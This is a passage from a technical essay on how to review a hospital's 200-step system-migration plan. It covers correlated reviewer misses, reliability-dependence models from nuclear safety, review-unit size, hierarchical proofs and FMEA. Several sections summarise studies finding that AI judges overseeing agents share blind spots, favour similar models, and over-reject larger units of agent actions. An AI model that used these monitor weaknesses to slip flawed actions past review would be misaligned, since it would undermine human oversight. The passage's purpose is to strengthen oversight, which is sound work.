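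joint miss rate = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

Assurance is then 90% instead of 98%. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would raise it to 90.5%, and adding more would leave it there, because extra reviewers can only catch flaws outside the blind spot. Halving the first reviewer's miss rate would help about as much as adding the second reviewer, and may be cheaper. The blind spot matters even more if the hospital favours planners whose plans usually win approval, since the flaws in those plans may be concentrated in the blind spot.

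A common measure of this overlap is the phi coefficient, φ, the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. It is 0 if the reviewers miss flaws independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. For two reviewers with the same miss rate:

joint miss rate = m² + φm(1 − m)

In the example, φ is about 0.47. Much smaller values also matter because m² is so small. At a 10% miss rate, a φ of 0.11 doubles the joint miss rate.

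### Why separate reviewers miss the same flaws

Reviewers can miss the same flaws without sharing any training, because some flaws are harder to see than others. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) mathematically modeled how separately written programs fail on the same inputs. The same reasoning applies to reviewers who miss the same flaws.

A flaw's difficulty, θ, is the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses it. The miss rate, m, is the average of θ over all flaws. Two randomly chosen reviewers both miss a particular flaw with probability θ², so their joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all flaws, which equals m² plus the variance of θ.

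joint miss rate = m² + Var(θ)

The variance in the chance of missing each flaw is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, two reviewers both miss the same flaw more often than they would if their misses were independent, even if they work separately.

For example, suppose each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing an easy flaw and a 55% chance of missing a hard one, and a tenth of flaws are hard. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the joint miss rate for two reviewers is 3.25% instead of 1%, and their assurance is 94%. More reviewers would still help, because each has some chance of seeing even the hard flaws. Three would give 97% and five 99%. In this example, φ is 0.25. If the same φ came from flaws that no reviewer could see, no number of reviewers would get past 95%. So the hospital can't work out how much a third reviewer would add from the correlation between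 two.

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

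Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If programs with those failure rates failed independently, about 127 such tests would be expected. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Shared teaching doesn't seem to explain this, because the joint failures often involved programs from both universities. Some mistakes were easy to make. For instance, you can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only zero. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that ordinary testing removes the individual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, a planner who checks her own work carefully may hand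 over fewer flaws, but a larger share will be ones everyone tends to miss.

The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers said they had never claimed that the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures implies. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reached a similar view in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field. They considered the assumption untenable, but thought the evidence clear that using different versions improves reliability by some uncertain amount.

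### How nuclear analysts allow for dependence

THERP, Swain and Guttmann's method for nuclear plants, defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has an equation for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first. In these equations, k is the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent. The table applies the equations to the hospital's two reviewers, with k = 10%.

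| Dependence | Equation | Second reviewer also misses | Plan-level assurance | Length limit for 90% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 98% | 1,053 steps |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 97% | 726 steps |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 23% | 96% | 460 steps |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 90% | 191 steps |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 82% | 105 steps |

Each equation is a weighted average of k and 1. The weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high. If both reviewers have the same miss rate, this weight equals φ, so a shared blind spot that causes half of their misses produces close to high dependence.

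Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the weights have no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park replaced the five levels with a single adjustable weight and estimated it from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the weight ranges from about 20% to 100%, always above THERP's moderate level. Weights in this range would put the hospital's assurance with two reviewers between 82% and 95%.

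These estimates are too rough to use yet, and Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. Each estimate rests on one or two trials in which a student failed both actions. The calculation also assumes that students would fail the second action only 0.1% of the time if the actions were independent, although they failed the first actions in 6% to 33% of trials. If the true rate for the second action were 10%, the lowest estimate would fall from 20% to 11%. And the data describe one person doing two actions in a row, whereas the hospital has two people judging the same step.

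THERP's top level can also be impossible. *Human Failure Event Dependence*, a 2016 paper from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that if the second failure is rarer than the first, it can't follow the first every time. If one reviewer misses 10% of flaws and the other only 2%, the second can miss at most a fifth of what the first missed. The paper also covers negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. THERP leaves this out, but a pharmacist and a database engineer could show it if each tends to see what the other overlooks, and together they could do better than 98%.

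Under SPAR-H, the NRC's simpler method, a second checker has at least moderate dependence, and a third or fourth has at least high dependence. If we count the hospital's two reviewers as the first and second checkers of the planner's work, assurance is at most 96%, and a third reviewer raises it only to about 98%. However, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) restricts this rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because the two trust each other and use no form. The rule doesn't cover reviewers who work alone and record their verdicts separately.

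Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence between failures to a shared, mistaken understanding of the situation, and this explanation is more useful to the hospital than the rule. If the first person made a slip, such as losing her place on the page, the next person is no more likely to fail. If she misunderstood the situation and nothing new corrects the misunderstanding, another failure becomes more likely. After a missed flaw, the hospital should therefore ask why the reviewer approved the step. A second reviewer protects well against skipped lines but may not protect at all against a false belief about the new system.

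The NRC's newer approach, IDHEAS-DEP, turns this idea into a procedure. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) describe it in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*. An analyst first looks for five possible links between two human failures: the same equipment or function, closeness in time, the same people, the same place and the same written procedure. If none applies, the failures are independent. Otherwise, the analyst asks how the first failure would change the conditions for the second. It might directly alter the second task, use up something both tasks need, or cause people to misunderstand what is happening.

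In quick estimates for tasks on the same system, a wrong picture of events adds 5%, 10% or 30% to the second error probability, depending on how wrong it is. (The analyst combines the two as separate chances of failure, so 10% and 30% make 37%.) For the hospital's reviewers, assurance would be about 97%, 96% or 93%. But the method assumes that the first failure affects the second, and a reviewer who works alone doesn't know what her colleague approved. The reviewers do share the specification, however. IDHEAS-DEP assumes complete dependence if both tasks use the same procedure, faults in the procedure are likely to cause the first failure, and nobody has a chance to correct that failure before the second task. If the specification wrongly gives the old weight field in kilograms, two reviewers who both rely on it are no better than one.

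### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

Extra reviews cost little when AI models do them. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how cheap AI-written programs have revived interest in making many versions of the same software. A hospital could just as easily ask nine models to review its plan, but models from different companies also share errors, and the better models seem to share more of them.

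*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked randomly. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers allowed for models from the same company. This suggests that the models share misconceptions and aren't just guessing when a question is hard. This agreement rate differs from φ, which depends on how often two models are wrong on the same question, whatever answers they give.

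Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When nine models judged the answers of 39 others, the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Using a different model to review an AI-written plan may therefore not be enough if the two models make similar mistakes.

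Two studies from 2026 express the overlap as an *effective number of reviewers*, the number of independent reviewers who would provide as much information as the actual ones. For k reviewers with an average correlation of φ, it is:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the formula, adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items,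 compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

The 90.9% isn't comparable to the plan-level assurances above. Kohli's judges were each wrong on about a third of the items, which were chosen to include many that people disagree about. In the hospital's plan, 99% of steps are sound before review, so unanimous approval of a single step would be right far more than 90.9% of the time.

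The effective number can also be badly misleading in the wrong formula. It is about 2.1 for a large panel in which half of each reviewer's misses come from the shared blind spot. Treating that panel as 2.1 independent reviewers gives an assurance of 98%, but the true figure is 90.5%. The effective number measures how much a panel's average vote varies by chance, but when one rejection is enough to send a step back, assurance depends on how often every reviewer misses the same flaw. In Kohli's data, about a sixth of an average judge's errors were on items that all nine judges got wrong. If a sixth of our reviewer's misses were flaws that no reviewer could catch, assurance could reach at most about 97%, which is better than "two effective votes" might suggest.

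In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), language models judged which of two responses was better. Five small open-weight models, each given two prompts, served as ten judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Three of the strongest current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The correlation between the errors of strong and weak models was only 0.07.

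The table shows what these correlations would mean for two reviewers of the hospital's plan if each missed 10% of flaws.

| Reviewers | Average correlation | Plan-level assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 89% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 91% |
| Ten judges from small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 94% |
| A leading model and a small one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 97% |

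The last row overstates assurance, because the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. For two reviewers with different miss rates, the joint miss rate is m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)). With miss rates of 10% and 34%, assurance is 92%, still slightly better than adding a second leading model at a correlation of 0.56. But if the small model also wrongly rejected 34% of sound steps, it would send 67 sound steps back to the planner, which few hospitals would accept.

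All of these studies had models judge sentences, answers or short responses, not the steps of a plan. Their errors include both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, but only wrong approvals affect the joint miss rate. Some of those errors may be fair disagreements with a debatable label, which would make the models' errors look more correlated than they are. I would not apply any particular φ from these studies to the hospital, but assuming φ is zero for two AI reviewers would be hard to defend.

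### When one reviewer's misses cluster

Assurance is lower when two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws than when their misses are independent. However, correlation between one reviewer's misses on different steps raises assurance, because the misses are then concentrated in fewer plans, just as concentrating flaws in a few plans leaves more plans without any.

Suppose a single reviewer misses every flaw in one plan in ten, perhaps because she has the wrong specification, and catches every flaw in the rest. Her average miss rate is still 10%. Nine plans in ten are certain to be clean after review, and the tenth is clean only if it had no flaws to begin with.

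plan-level assurance = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99^200 ≈ 0.91

This is well above the 82% for a reviewer whose misses fall at random. Assurance also never drops below 90%, however long the plan is. At 1,000 steps, it would be 90%, compared with 37% for random misses. The advantage disappears with a stricter target of 99%, which limits plans to 10 steps either way, because two undetected flaws would be rare in such a short plan even with random misses.

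The average is still 0.2 undetected flaws per plan, but the flaws now come in groups. If someone carrying out the plan finds a flaw the reviewer missed, there will be about 0.2 others on average if the reviewer's misses are random, but about two if they are clustered. Unless the hospital knows that the miss was a one-off, it should stop and have someone review the whole plan again.

Clustered misses can also recur in similar plans. Suppose ten hospitals each write a 200-step plan and use the same reviewer. With random misses, about two of the ten plans would contain an undetected flaw. If a wrong specification affects all ten reviews or none, there is a 90% chance that no plan has an undetected flaw and a 10% chance that about nine do. Each hospital then has a 91% chance that its plan has no undetected flaw, which looks better than with random misses, but whoever is responsible for all ten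 may not prefer it.

A second reviewer helps with this kind of failure only if she fails on different plans from the first. If each reviewer independently fails on a tenth of plans, both fail on 1% of them, and assurance is 99%. Assurance stays at 91% if the same wrong specification misleads them both.

### Making the second review different

Whaley and Kelly think that new information is the best way to break dependence between two people. A different crew or a long gap may not be enough, because a whole organisation can share the same mistaken idea. Aircraft designers apply a similar principle, which Littlewood and colleagues call functional diversity, when they fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical effects. The hospital could have one reviewer compare each step with the specification and the other work out what the step would do to real patient records, so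 that an error in the specification would mislead only the first reviewer.

Even a small change in what a reviewer sees may help, but how much is hard to predict. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test in which researchers took inputs that had made programs from the 27-version experiment fail, altered them slightly, and ran the programs again. The chance of failing again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

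A second reviewer that uses a different method is less dependable if it works from the same information as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two classifier-like models that return only probabilities with ordinary language models that reason before answering. Both kinds marked essays, chatbot replies and other texts against the same criteria. On the errors that the classifiers made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 87% of the time for one classifier and 96% for the other, compared with about half if their errors were independent. The classifiers were much cheaper, but having a language model check their low-confidence verdicts added little accuracy.

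Pairing a person with a model seems more promising, though the evidence is indirect. Kohli found that items people disagreed about explained only about 7% of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. The models were mostly failing together for reasons unrelated to what people find hard, so a person might catch some of what they all miss. Kohli also gives a higher effective number for the human annotators than for the models, 5.8 on the same task, but the annotators' majority defined the right answers, which probably inflates their number. The person should record her verdict before she sees the model's, because otherwise she may adopt its mistakes.

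Keeping reviewers apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used separately developed software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements. Two hospital reviewers who never talk may both notice something odd about the weights and assume the specification is right. They can reduce this risk by recording their verdicts separately and then comparing notes.

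The hospital can check how much its reviewers' blind spots overlap by showing both reviewers the same planted flaws. With 100 flaws and a 10% miss rate for each reviewer, independent reviewers would both miss about one, while reviewers with the half-shared blind spot would both miss about five. Twenty flaws would be far too few to tell the difference. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. The hospital has a more modest target but faces a milder form of the same problem. Even if its reviewers together caught all 100 planted flaws, their joint miss rate could be as high as 3%, which would support an assurance of only 94%.

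## Choosing how many steps to review at a time

So far, the hospital's reviewers have judged one step at a time. They could instead judge five steps together, or a whole stage of the move. The *review unit*, L, is the number of steps a reviewer judges in one decision. The 200-step plan takes 200 decisions if L is 1 and 25 if L is 8.

A reviewer who checks only a few steps at a time can look closely at each one but may not know what it is for or what came before it. If she checks many steps at once, she can see how they fit together, but she has to give a single verdict on all of them and may settle for a general impression.

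### Assurance and false alarms by unit size

Let m(L) be the chance that a reviewer approves a unit containing a flaw, and f(L) the chance that she rejects a sound unit. A unit contains at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q)^L. If the planner finds and repairs every flaw in a rejected unit:

assurance = (1 − [1 − (1 − q)^L] × m(L))^(n/L)

false alarms = (n/L) × (1 − q)^L × f(L)

A unit of eight steps is nearly eight times as likely to contain a flaw as a single step, but the plan has an eighth as many units. These effects almost cancel, so for small units of L steps, assurance is close to e^(−nq × m(L)). With a miss rate of 10%, assurance is 82% whether a unit has one step or eight. Unit size therefore affects assurance mainly through any effect it has on the miss rate.

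Counting false alarms can be misleading, because reviewing more steps at a time can produce fewer false alarms but send back more sound steps. Suppose each sound step has an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection. A reviewer who judges single steps raises about six false alarms and sends back six sound steps. If she judges eight at a time, she raises about five, but each sends back all eight steps, for a total of 40 sound steps, unless she says which step she objects to.

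### Why splitting a step doesn't lower the risk

The hospital could also make its units smaller by splitting every step in two, but this alone would leave assurance at 82%. The plan would have 400 steps but contain the same mistakes, so the flaw rate per step would fall from 1% to about 0.5%. Assurance would appear to fall to 67% only if the flaw rate were wrongly kept at 1%. Splitting helps only if reviewers are better at spotting a flaw in half a step.

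They may be worse at it. Suppose the planner splits step 118, with its missing unit conversion, in two.

> Step 118a. For each child under two, read the number in the old weight field (pounds).
>
> Step 118b. Write that number in the new weight field (kilograms).

Step 118a has no error on its own, and a reviewer who sees only 118b doesn't know that the number is in pounds. The flaw has become a fault between steps, which the assurance formula leaves out, so the formula counts one flaw fewer even though the babies' weights are still wrong.

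### An experiment on unit size

The effect of unit size is hard to learn from ordinary work. AI critics did worse on DeltaBench's longer chains, and Cisco's reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes, but the longer material may also have differed in other ways. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) avoided this problem by putting the same error at the end of units of different sizes.

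The researchers started with correct plans for two kinds of AI agent. One handled orders, exchanges and returns for an online shop, and the other did tasks across several apps in a test environment called AppWorld. In each plan, the researchers replaced one action that changes stored data with a wrong one, such as exchanging an item for a version the customer hadn't asked for, or cancelling another customer's order. They checked that the software would accept every wrong action, so none had an obvious technical fault. They paired each flawed plan with a sound version that kept the correct action.

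Six AI models then judged units of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 actions, each ending with the chosen action. They judged the sound and flawed versions in separate sessions. The researchers scored the models on the share of flawed units they rejected (the catch rate) minus the share of sound units they rejected. This score, known as Youden's index or informedness, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that rejects everything, because both shares are then 100%.

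The table gives the shop results for the main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and for the best one, Claude Opus 4.8.

| Actions per unit | Llama: catch | Llama: false rejection | Llama: score | Claude: catch | Claude: false rejection | Claude: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.68 |
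| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.26 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

On units of eight, Llama rejected 29 of the 31 sound units, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether a unit was flawed, even though its catch rate alone would favor that size. The other five judges also scored about zero on units of eight shop actions. In AppWorld, the judges' scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.66 on single actions but only from 0.05 to 0.29 on units of eight.

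Every judge did best reviewing one or two actions at a time in both settings. Llama did best with two in the shop because, when it reviewed a single action, it often flagged mismatches that didn't exist. For example, it rejected one exchange even though the requested and proposed items were identical. Including one earlier action removed many of these mistakes.

Asking for a separate verdict on each action in the unit didn't solve the problem. Llama still objected to at least one action in 94% of the sound eight-action shop units, compared with 16% of single actions. More reasoning and reworded instructions didn't remove the advantage of short units either.

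### Judging without the results of earlier actions

With larger units, the judge also had to assess later actions without seeing the results of earlier ones, because the agent hadn't yet carried out any of the actions in the unit. If the unit began by looking up an order, for example, the judge had to decide whether a later exchange was right without knowing what the order contained. As units grew, the judges' stated reasons for rejecting sound units shifted from mismatched details towards missing evidence.

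To test this explanation, Han and colleagues gave Llama the real results of every earlier action in the unit. In the shop, its false rejection rate for units of eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29%, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.49. Adding meaningless text of similar length did not have this effect. Missing results therefore explain much of the decline in the shop, though Llama still scored highest on units of two actions. In AppWorld, providing the results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and the researchers could not identify what caused the rest.

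The hospital's reviewers have no results from earlier steps, whatever the unit size, so short units would help them less than they did in the experiment. The planner could write down what each earlier step should produce, but that may not be enough. When the researchers gave Llama predicted results instead of real ones, it regained almost none of the reliability it had lost at eight actions.

### Errors in the middle of a unit

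A flaw can be anywhere in a unit, but in the main experiment it was always last. In a smaller test with the shop plans, the error was the fourth of eight actions instead. Llama's catch rate fell from 97% to 88%, Qwen2.5-72B's from 100% to 70% and Qwen2.5-14B's from 100% to 24%. (Qwen2.5-14B rejected every sound unit of eight, so the 24% presumably counts only rejections that would have stopped the plan at or before the error.) The table's catch rates for larger units are therefore too high, particularly for weaker judges.

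### How far to trust the experiment

The shop test had only 31 sound cases, and its 200 flawed cases used the same 31 starting points. Claude's false rejection rate of 3.2% is one case in 31, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 17%. Results on AppWorld, which had 200 sound cases, also favored short units, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single rate.

Each flawed unit contained one planted error that resembled an accidental mistake. When the researchers looked at errors that agents had made themselves, catch rates again rose with unit size, but the score did not peak at short units as it had with planted errors. The judges also rejected fewer sound units when an AI agent had written them, though they still rejected more as the units grew. The experiment is good evidence that a high catch rate on large units can be misleading, but weaker evidence that two steps is the right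 size for any particular plan. It didn't test human reviewers.

### The 200-step plan at different unit sizes

Suppose the judges reviewed the hospital's plan with the rates they had in the shop test.

| Judge and unit size | Plan-level assurance | Sound units sent back | Steps in those units | Chance of a flaw before the verdict | Chance of a flaw after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 step | 62% | 83 | 83 | 1% | 2% |
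| Llama, 2 steps | 66% | 19 | 38 | 2% | 8% |
| Llama, 5 steps | 85% | 31 | 153 | 5% | 6% |
| Llama, 8 steps | 94% | 22 | 173 | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude, 1 step | 97% | 6 | 6 | 1% | 24% |

Llama's 94% with units of eight steps is not a real improvement, because Llama sends back nearly the whole plan and the calculation assumes that the planner then finds every flaw in it. A rejection raises the chance that a unit is flawed from 7.7% to only 8.0%, so the planner might as well recheck everything without Llama's review.

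Claude does far better, but its 3% false rejection rate still means about six false alarms, and the hospital has to decide in advance who will resolve them.

The score gives the catch rate and the false rejection rate equal weight, so if there are 99 sound units for every flawed one, a missed flaw counts as much as 99 false alarms. Han and colleagues found that, at this flaw rate, units of one or two actions stayed best until a miss counted as much as about 240 false alarms. A wrong dose for a baby could easily be worse than that. But with misses weighted that heavily, larger units do little better than rejecting everything, so I would rather send the most dangerous steps to another reviewer than enlarge the units.

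### Showing the reviewer more than she judges

A reviewer can read more steps than she judges. Step 118b looks fine alone, but a reviewer who also reads 118a can see that the number is in pounds, even if she is judging only 118b.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model check a whole mathematical proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejected the proof if any check found an error. When checking a half or a quarter, the model had to concentrate on that part. On 1,000 olympiad-level solutions, GPT-5 mini caught 82% of the flawed ones this way, compared with about 66% in a single reading. It accepted 85% of the correct solutions, down from 92%. The share of flawed solutions caught minus the share of correct solutions rejected therefore rose from about 0.58 to 0.67.

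Some of this gain must come from checking up to seven times instead of once. Some of the rejections counted as false were also justified. The researchers looked at 20 proofs that GPT-5 mini had rejected and the human graders had marked correct, and judged that 10 contained a critical error and another six a minor one. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were nonsense.

Small units can also include the context needed to check them. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as blocks and then check each block separately. Every block states its assumptions, its conclusion and why the conclusion follows. On competition problems, this method caught about as many errors as judging the whole proof (roughly 90% after repeated runs), with fewer false alarms. On research papers, which are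 longer and harder, it caught clearly more. Rewriting can introduce mistakes, so the researchers added an optional check of the blocks against the original proof.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that shows the model the full problem and solution even when it is checking only a small part, because a correct part can seem wrong in isolation. A sensible starting point for the hospital's AI reviewer is to show it the specification and the surrounding plan, but ask for a verdict on only one or two steps at a time.

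### Lamport's hierarchical proofs

Human readers can also move between levels of detail. Leslie Lamport's *How to Write a Proof* (1993) proposes writing a proof as a short list of steps, each with its own proof in smaller steps, and so on. The writer adds levels until the lowest statements are obvious, and then adds one more. A reader starts at the top and reads the lower levels only where she wants more detail.

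In a later version, *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport (2011) suggests about 4 to 10 steps per level. Every list must end by showing that its steps together prove what they were meant to prove, a check that ordinary step-by-step review never includes.

Suppose the hospital divides its 200 steps into five stages, each with five groups of eight steps. As well as judging each step, a reviewer would ask whether each group achieves its purpose, whether the groups complete each stage, and whether the stages complete the move. This adds only 31 decisions to the original 200. One group's purpose might be to get every open laboratory order into the new system. A reviewer who checked the group against that purpose would have a good chance of noticing that an earlier step had already closed those orders.

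Lamport's evidence is his own experience. He once reread a textbook proof in which he had found an error about twenty years earlier, and it seemed correct. Within minutes of starting to rewrite it in his format, he found the error again. When he and Martín Abadi restructured proofs that Abadi had written, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were true. Since the people rewriting the proofs found these errors, the hospital's planner may benefit from the format as much as the reviewer does.

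Readers who were checking for errors liked the format, but those who wanted to skim were less happy with it. One referee of a later paper called the detailed proofs very tedious. Stopping at a high level also has a drawback that Lamport's readers may not have faced. If the hospital's reviewer never opens a group, she misses every flaw in its steps that doesn't show at the level above.

### How finely to divide a task

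Analysts of human error in nuclear plants have a similar disagreement. THERP models each step of a task, while a later method, ATHEANA, models a whole scenario or unsafe action. Boring and Joe (2014) argue in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* that methods can give different error probabilities partly because they divide tasks differently.

In a European comparison from the 1980s, several teams analysed the same human failure. The teams that divided the failure into more parts estimated lower probabilities for it. Their estimates were unrealistically low because they hadn't allowed properly for dependence between the parts. In the next round, all the teams had to use the same breakdown.

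Dividing a review into more parts can also lower the estimated chance of missing a flaw without making the reviewer any more careful. Suppose an analyst describes the review of step 118 as five chances to notice the missing conversion and gives the reviewer a 10% chance of failing at each. If the failures are independent, the reviewer misses the flaw once in 100,000 reviews. But if she believes the new system converts weights automatically, she will probably fail all five times.

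Some analysts guard against this by setting a minimum for the combined probability of several human errors. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, trace the practice to NRC guidance that this probability should generally not go below about 1 in 100,000. The stated reason is that analysts can't rule out unmodelled causes, such as a heart attack. But a fixed minimum can make a situation with two chances of recovery look as safe as one with five, and it doesn't show how to improve the work. For the hospital, a minimum is probably most useful as a warning to look for a shared cause.

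Boring and Joe also suggest grouping small tasks when they are logically related and involve the same people and equipment, as long as the grouping does not hide a dependence that the analyst needs to consider. These are reasonable rules for review units too. The steps that load patient registrations could form one unit, but the next unit should begin where the work passes to the pharmacy.

### A procedure for choosing the size

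The hospital can find a suitable size with a small trial before the main review.

1. Choose two or three sizes, such as one, two and eight steps. Move the boundaries slightly where a unit would otherwise mix different goals, teams or equipment.
2. Take units from old plans that people have checked thoroughly, and make a copy of each with one planted flaw. Use the same flaws at every size, and place them at the beginning, middle and end of the larger units.
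3. Have reviewers judge the units with the documents they will have in the real review. No human reviewer should see both versions of a unit, and an AI model should judge each one in a new session.
4. For each size, record the catch rate, the false rejection rate, the number of sound steps sent back and the time taken. With 100 sound and 100 flawed units per size, a difference in score of less than about 0.15 could easily be chance. If two sizes score about the same, choose the one that takes less work.
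5. Add a check wherever one unit hands over to the next. The planner writes down what each unit needs at the start and what it leaves at the end, including units and formats, and a reviewer compares the two.

The 200-step plan has 99 handovers with units of two steps and 24 with units of eight, so the hospital should count the work of handovers when it compares unit sizes. The reviewer also has to carry the record forward, because a step can undo something that a much later unit needs. If a unit closes all laboratory orders on Saturday, the record should still show this when she reaches the unit that copies open orders on Sunday.

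## Deciding which steps get the most review

Some flaws do more harm than others, although so far we have mostly treated them as equally bad. If the hospital's reviewer misses a flaw in the step that prints new appointment letters, some patients will ring the wrong clinic. If she misses the flaw in step 118, a baby could get more than twice the right dose of a drug. A step's *criticality* is how much harm follows if it has a flaw that the reviewer misses. If review time is limited, the hospital has to rate its steps by criticality and decide how much longer to spend on the critical ones.

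### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers often make such ratings with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that the US military set out in the late 1940s and that carmakers and hospitals now use too. A team lists the ways each part of a process could fail, along with each failure's effects, possible causes and existing checks. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the cause is likely to arise) and detection (how likely the existing checks are to miss it). Multiplying the three scores gives the *risk priority number*.

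risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

For step 118, where an error could cause an overdose, the hospital might give a severity of 9, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 5, which multiply to 90. For the appointment letters, where an error could mean a wrong phone number, it might give 3, 6 and 5, which also multiply to 90, so the two steps would rank equally despite the difference in severity.

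The scores are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. An overdose scored 9 is worse than a misdirected call scored 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. A flaw whose occurrence score rises from 2 to 3 may be several times as common, yet the product rises by only half. The effect of a small disagreement also depends heavily on the other scores. One extra point for detection adds 81 to the product if the other two scores are both 9, but 4 if they are both 2. And the scale from 1 to 1,000 looks more precise than it is, since only 120 of those values can occur.

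In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook on failure mode and effects analysis with a table that gives severity the most weight. In the VA's version of the method for health care, the team multiplies only severity and probability, each rated on a four-point scale. The team then answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an effective control already exists.

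People can agree on severity scores more easily when some points on the scale have examples. Anthropic had an AI model grade Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file was 0, deleting rows from a live database was 7 and leaking a company's entire source code was 10. A second scale recorded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The hospital should also score severity and approval separately, because retiring the old system is a critical step even if everyone wants it.

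### How much the plan depends on one step

*Birnbaum importance*, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, measures how much a whole system depends on one part. For a step in a plan, it is:

importance = P(plan works if the step is sound) − P(plan works if the step is flawed)

In the hospital's plan, the first probability is the chance that the other 199 steps are sound, or about 82%. The second is zero, because we count any flaw as a failure of the plan. Every step therefore has the same importance, so plan-level assurance gives no reason to review one step more closely than another.

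Safeguards can lower a step's importance. If the new system's dosing software rejected nine in ten wrongly converted weights, a flaw in step 118 would ruin the plan only a tenth of the time, and the step's importance would fall to about 8%.

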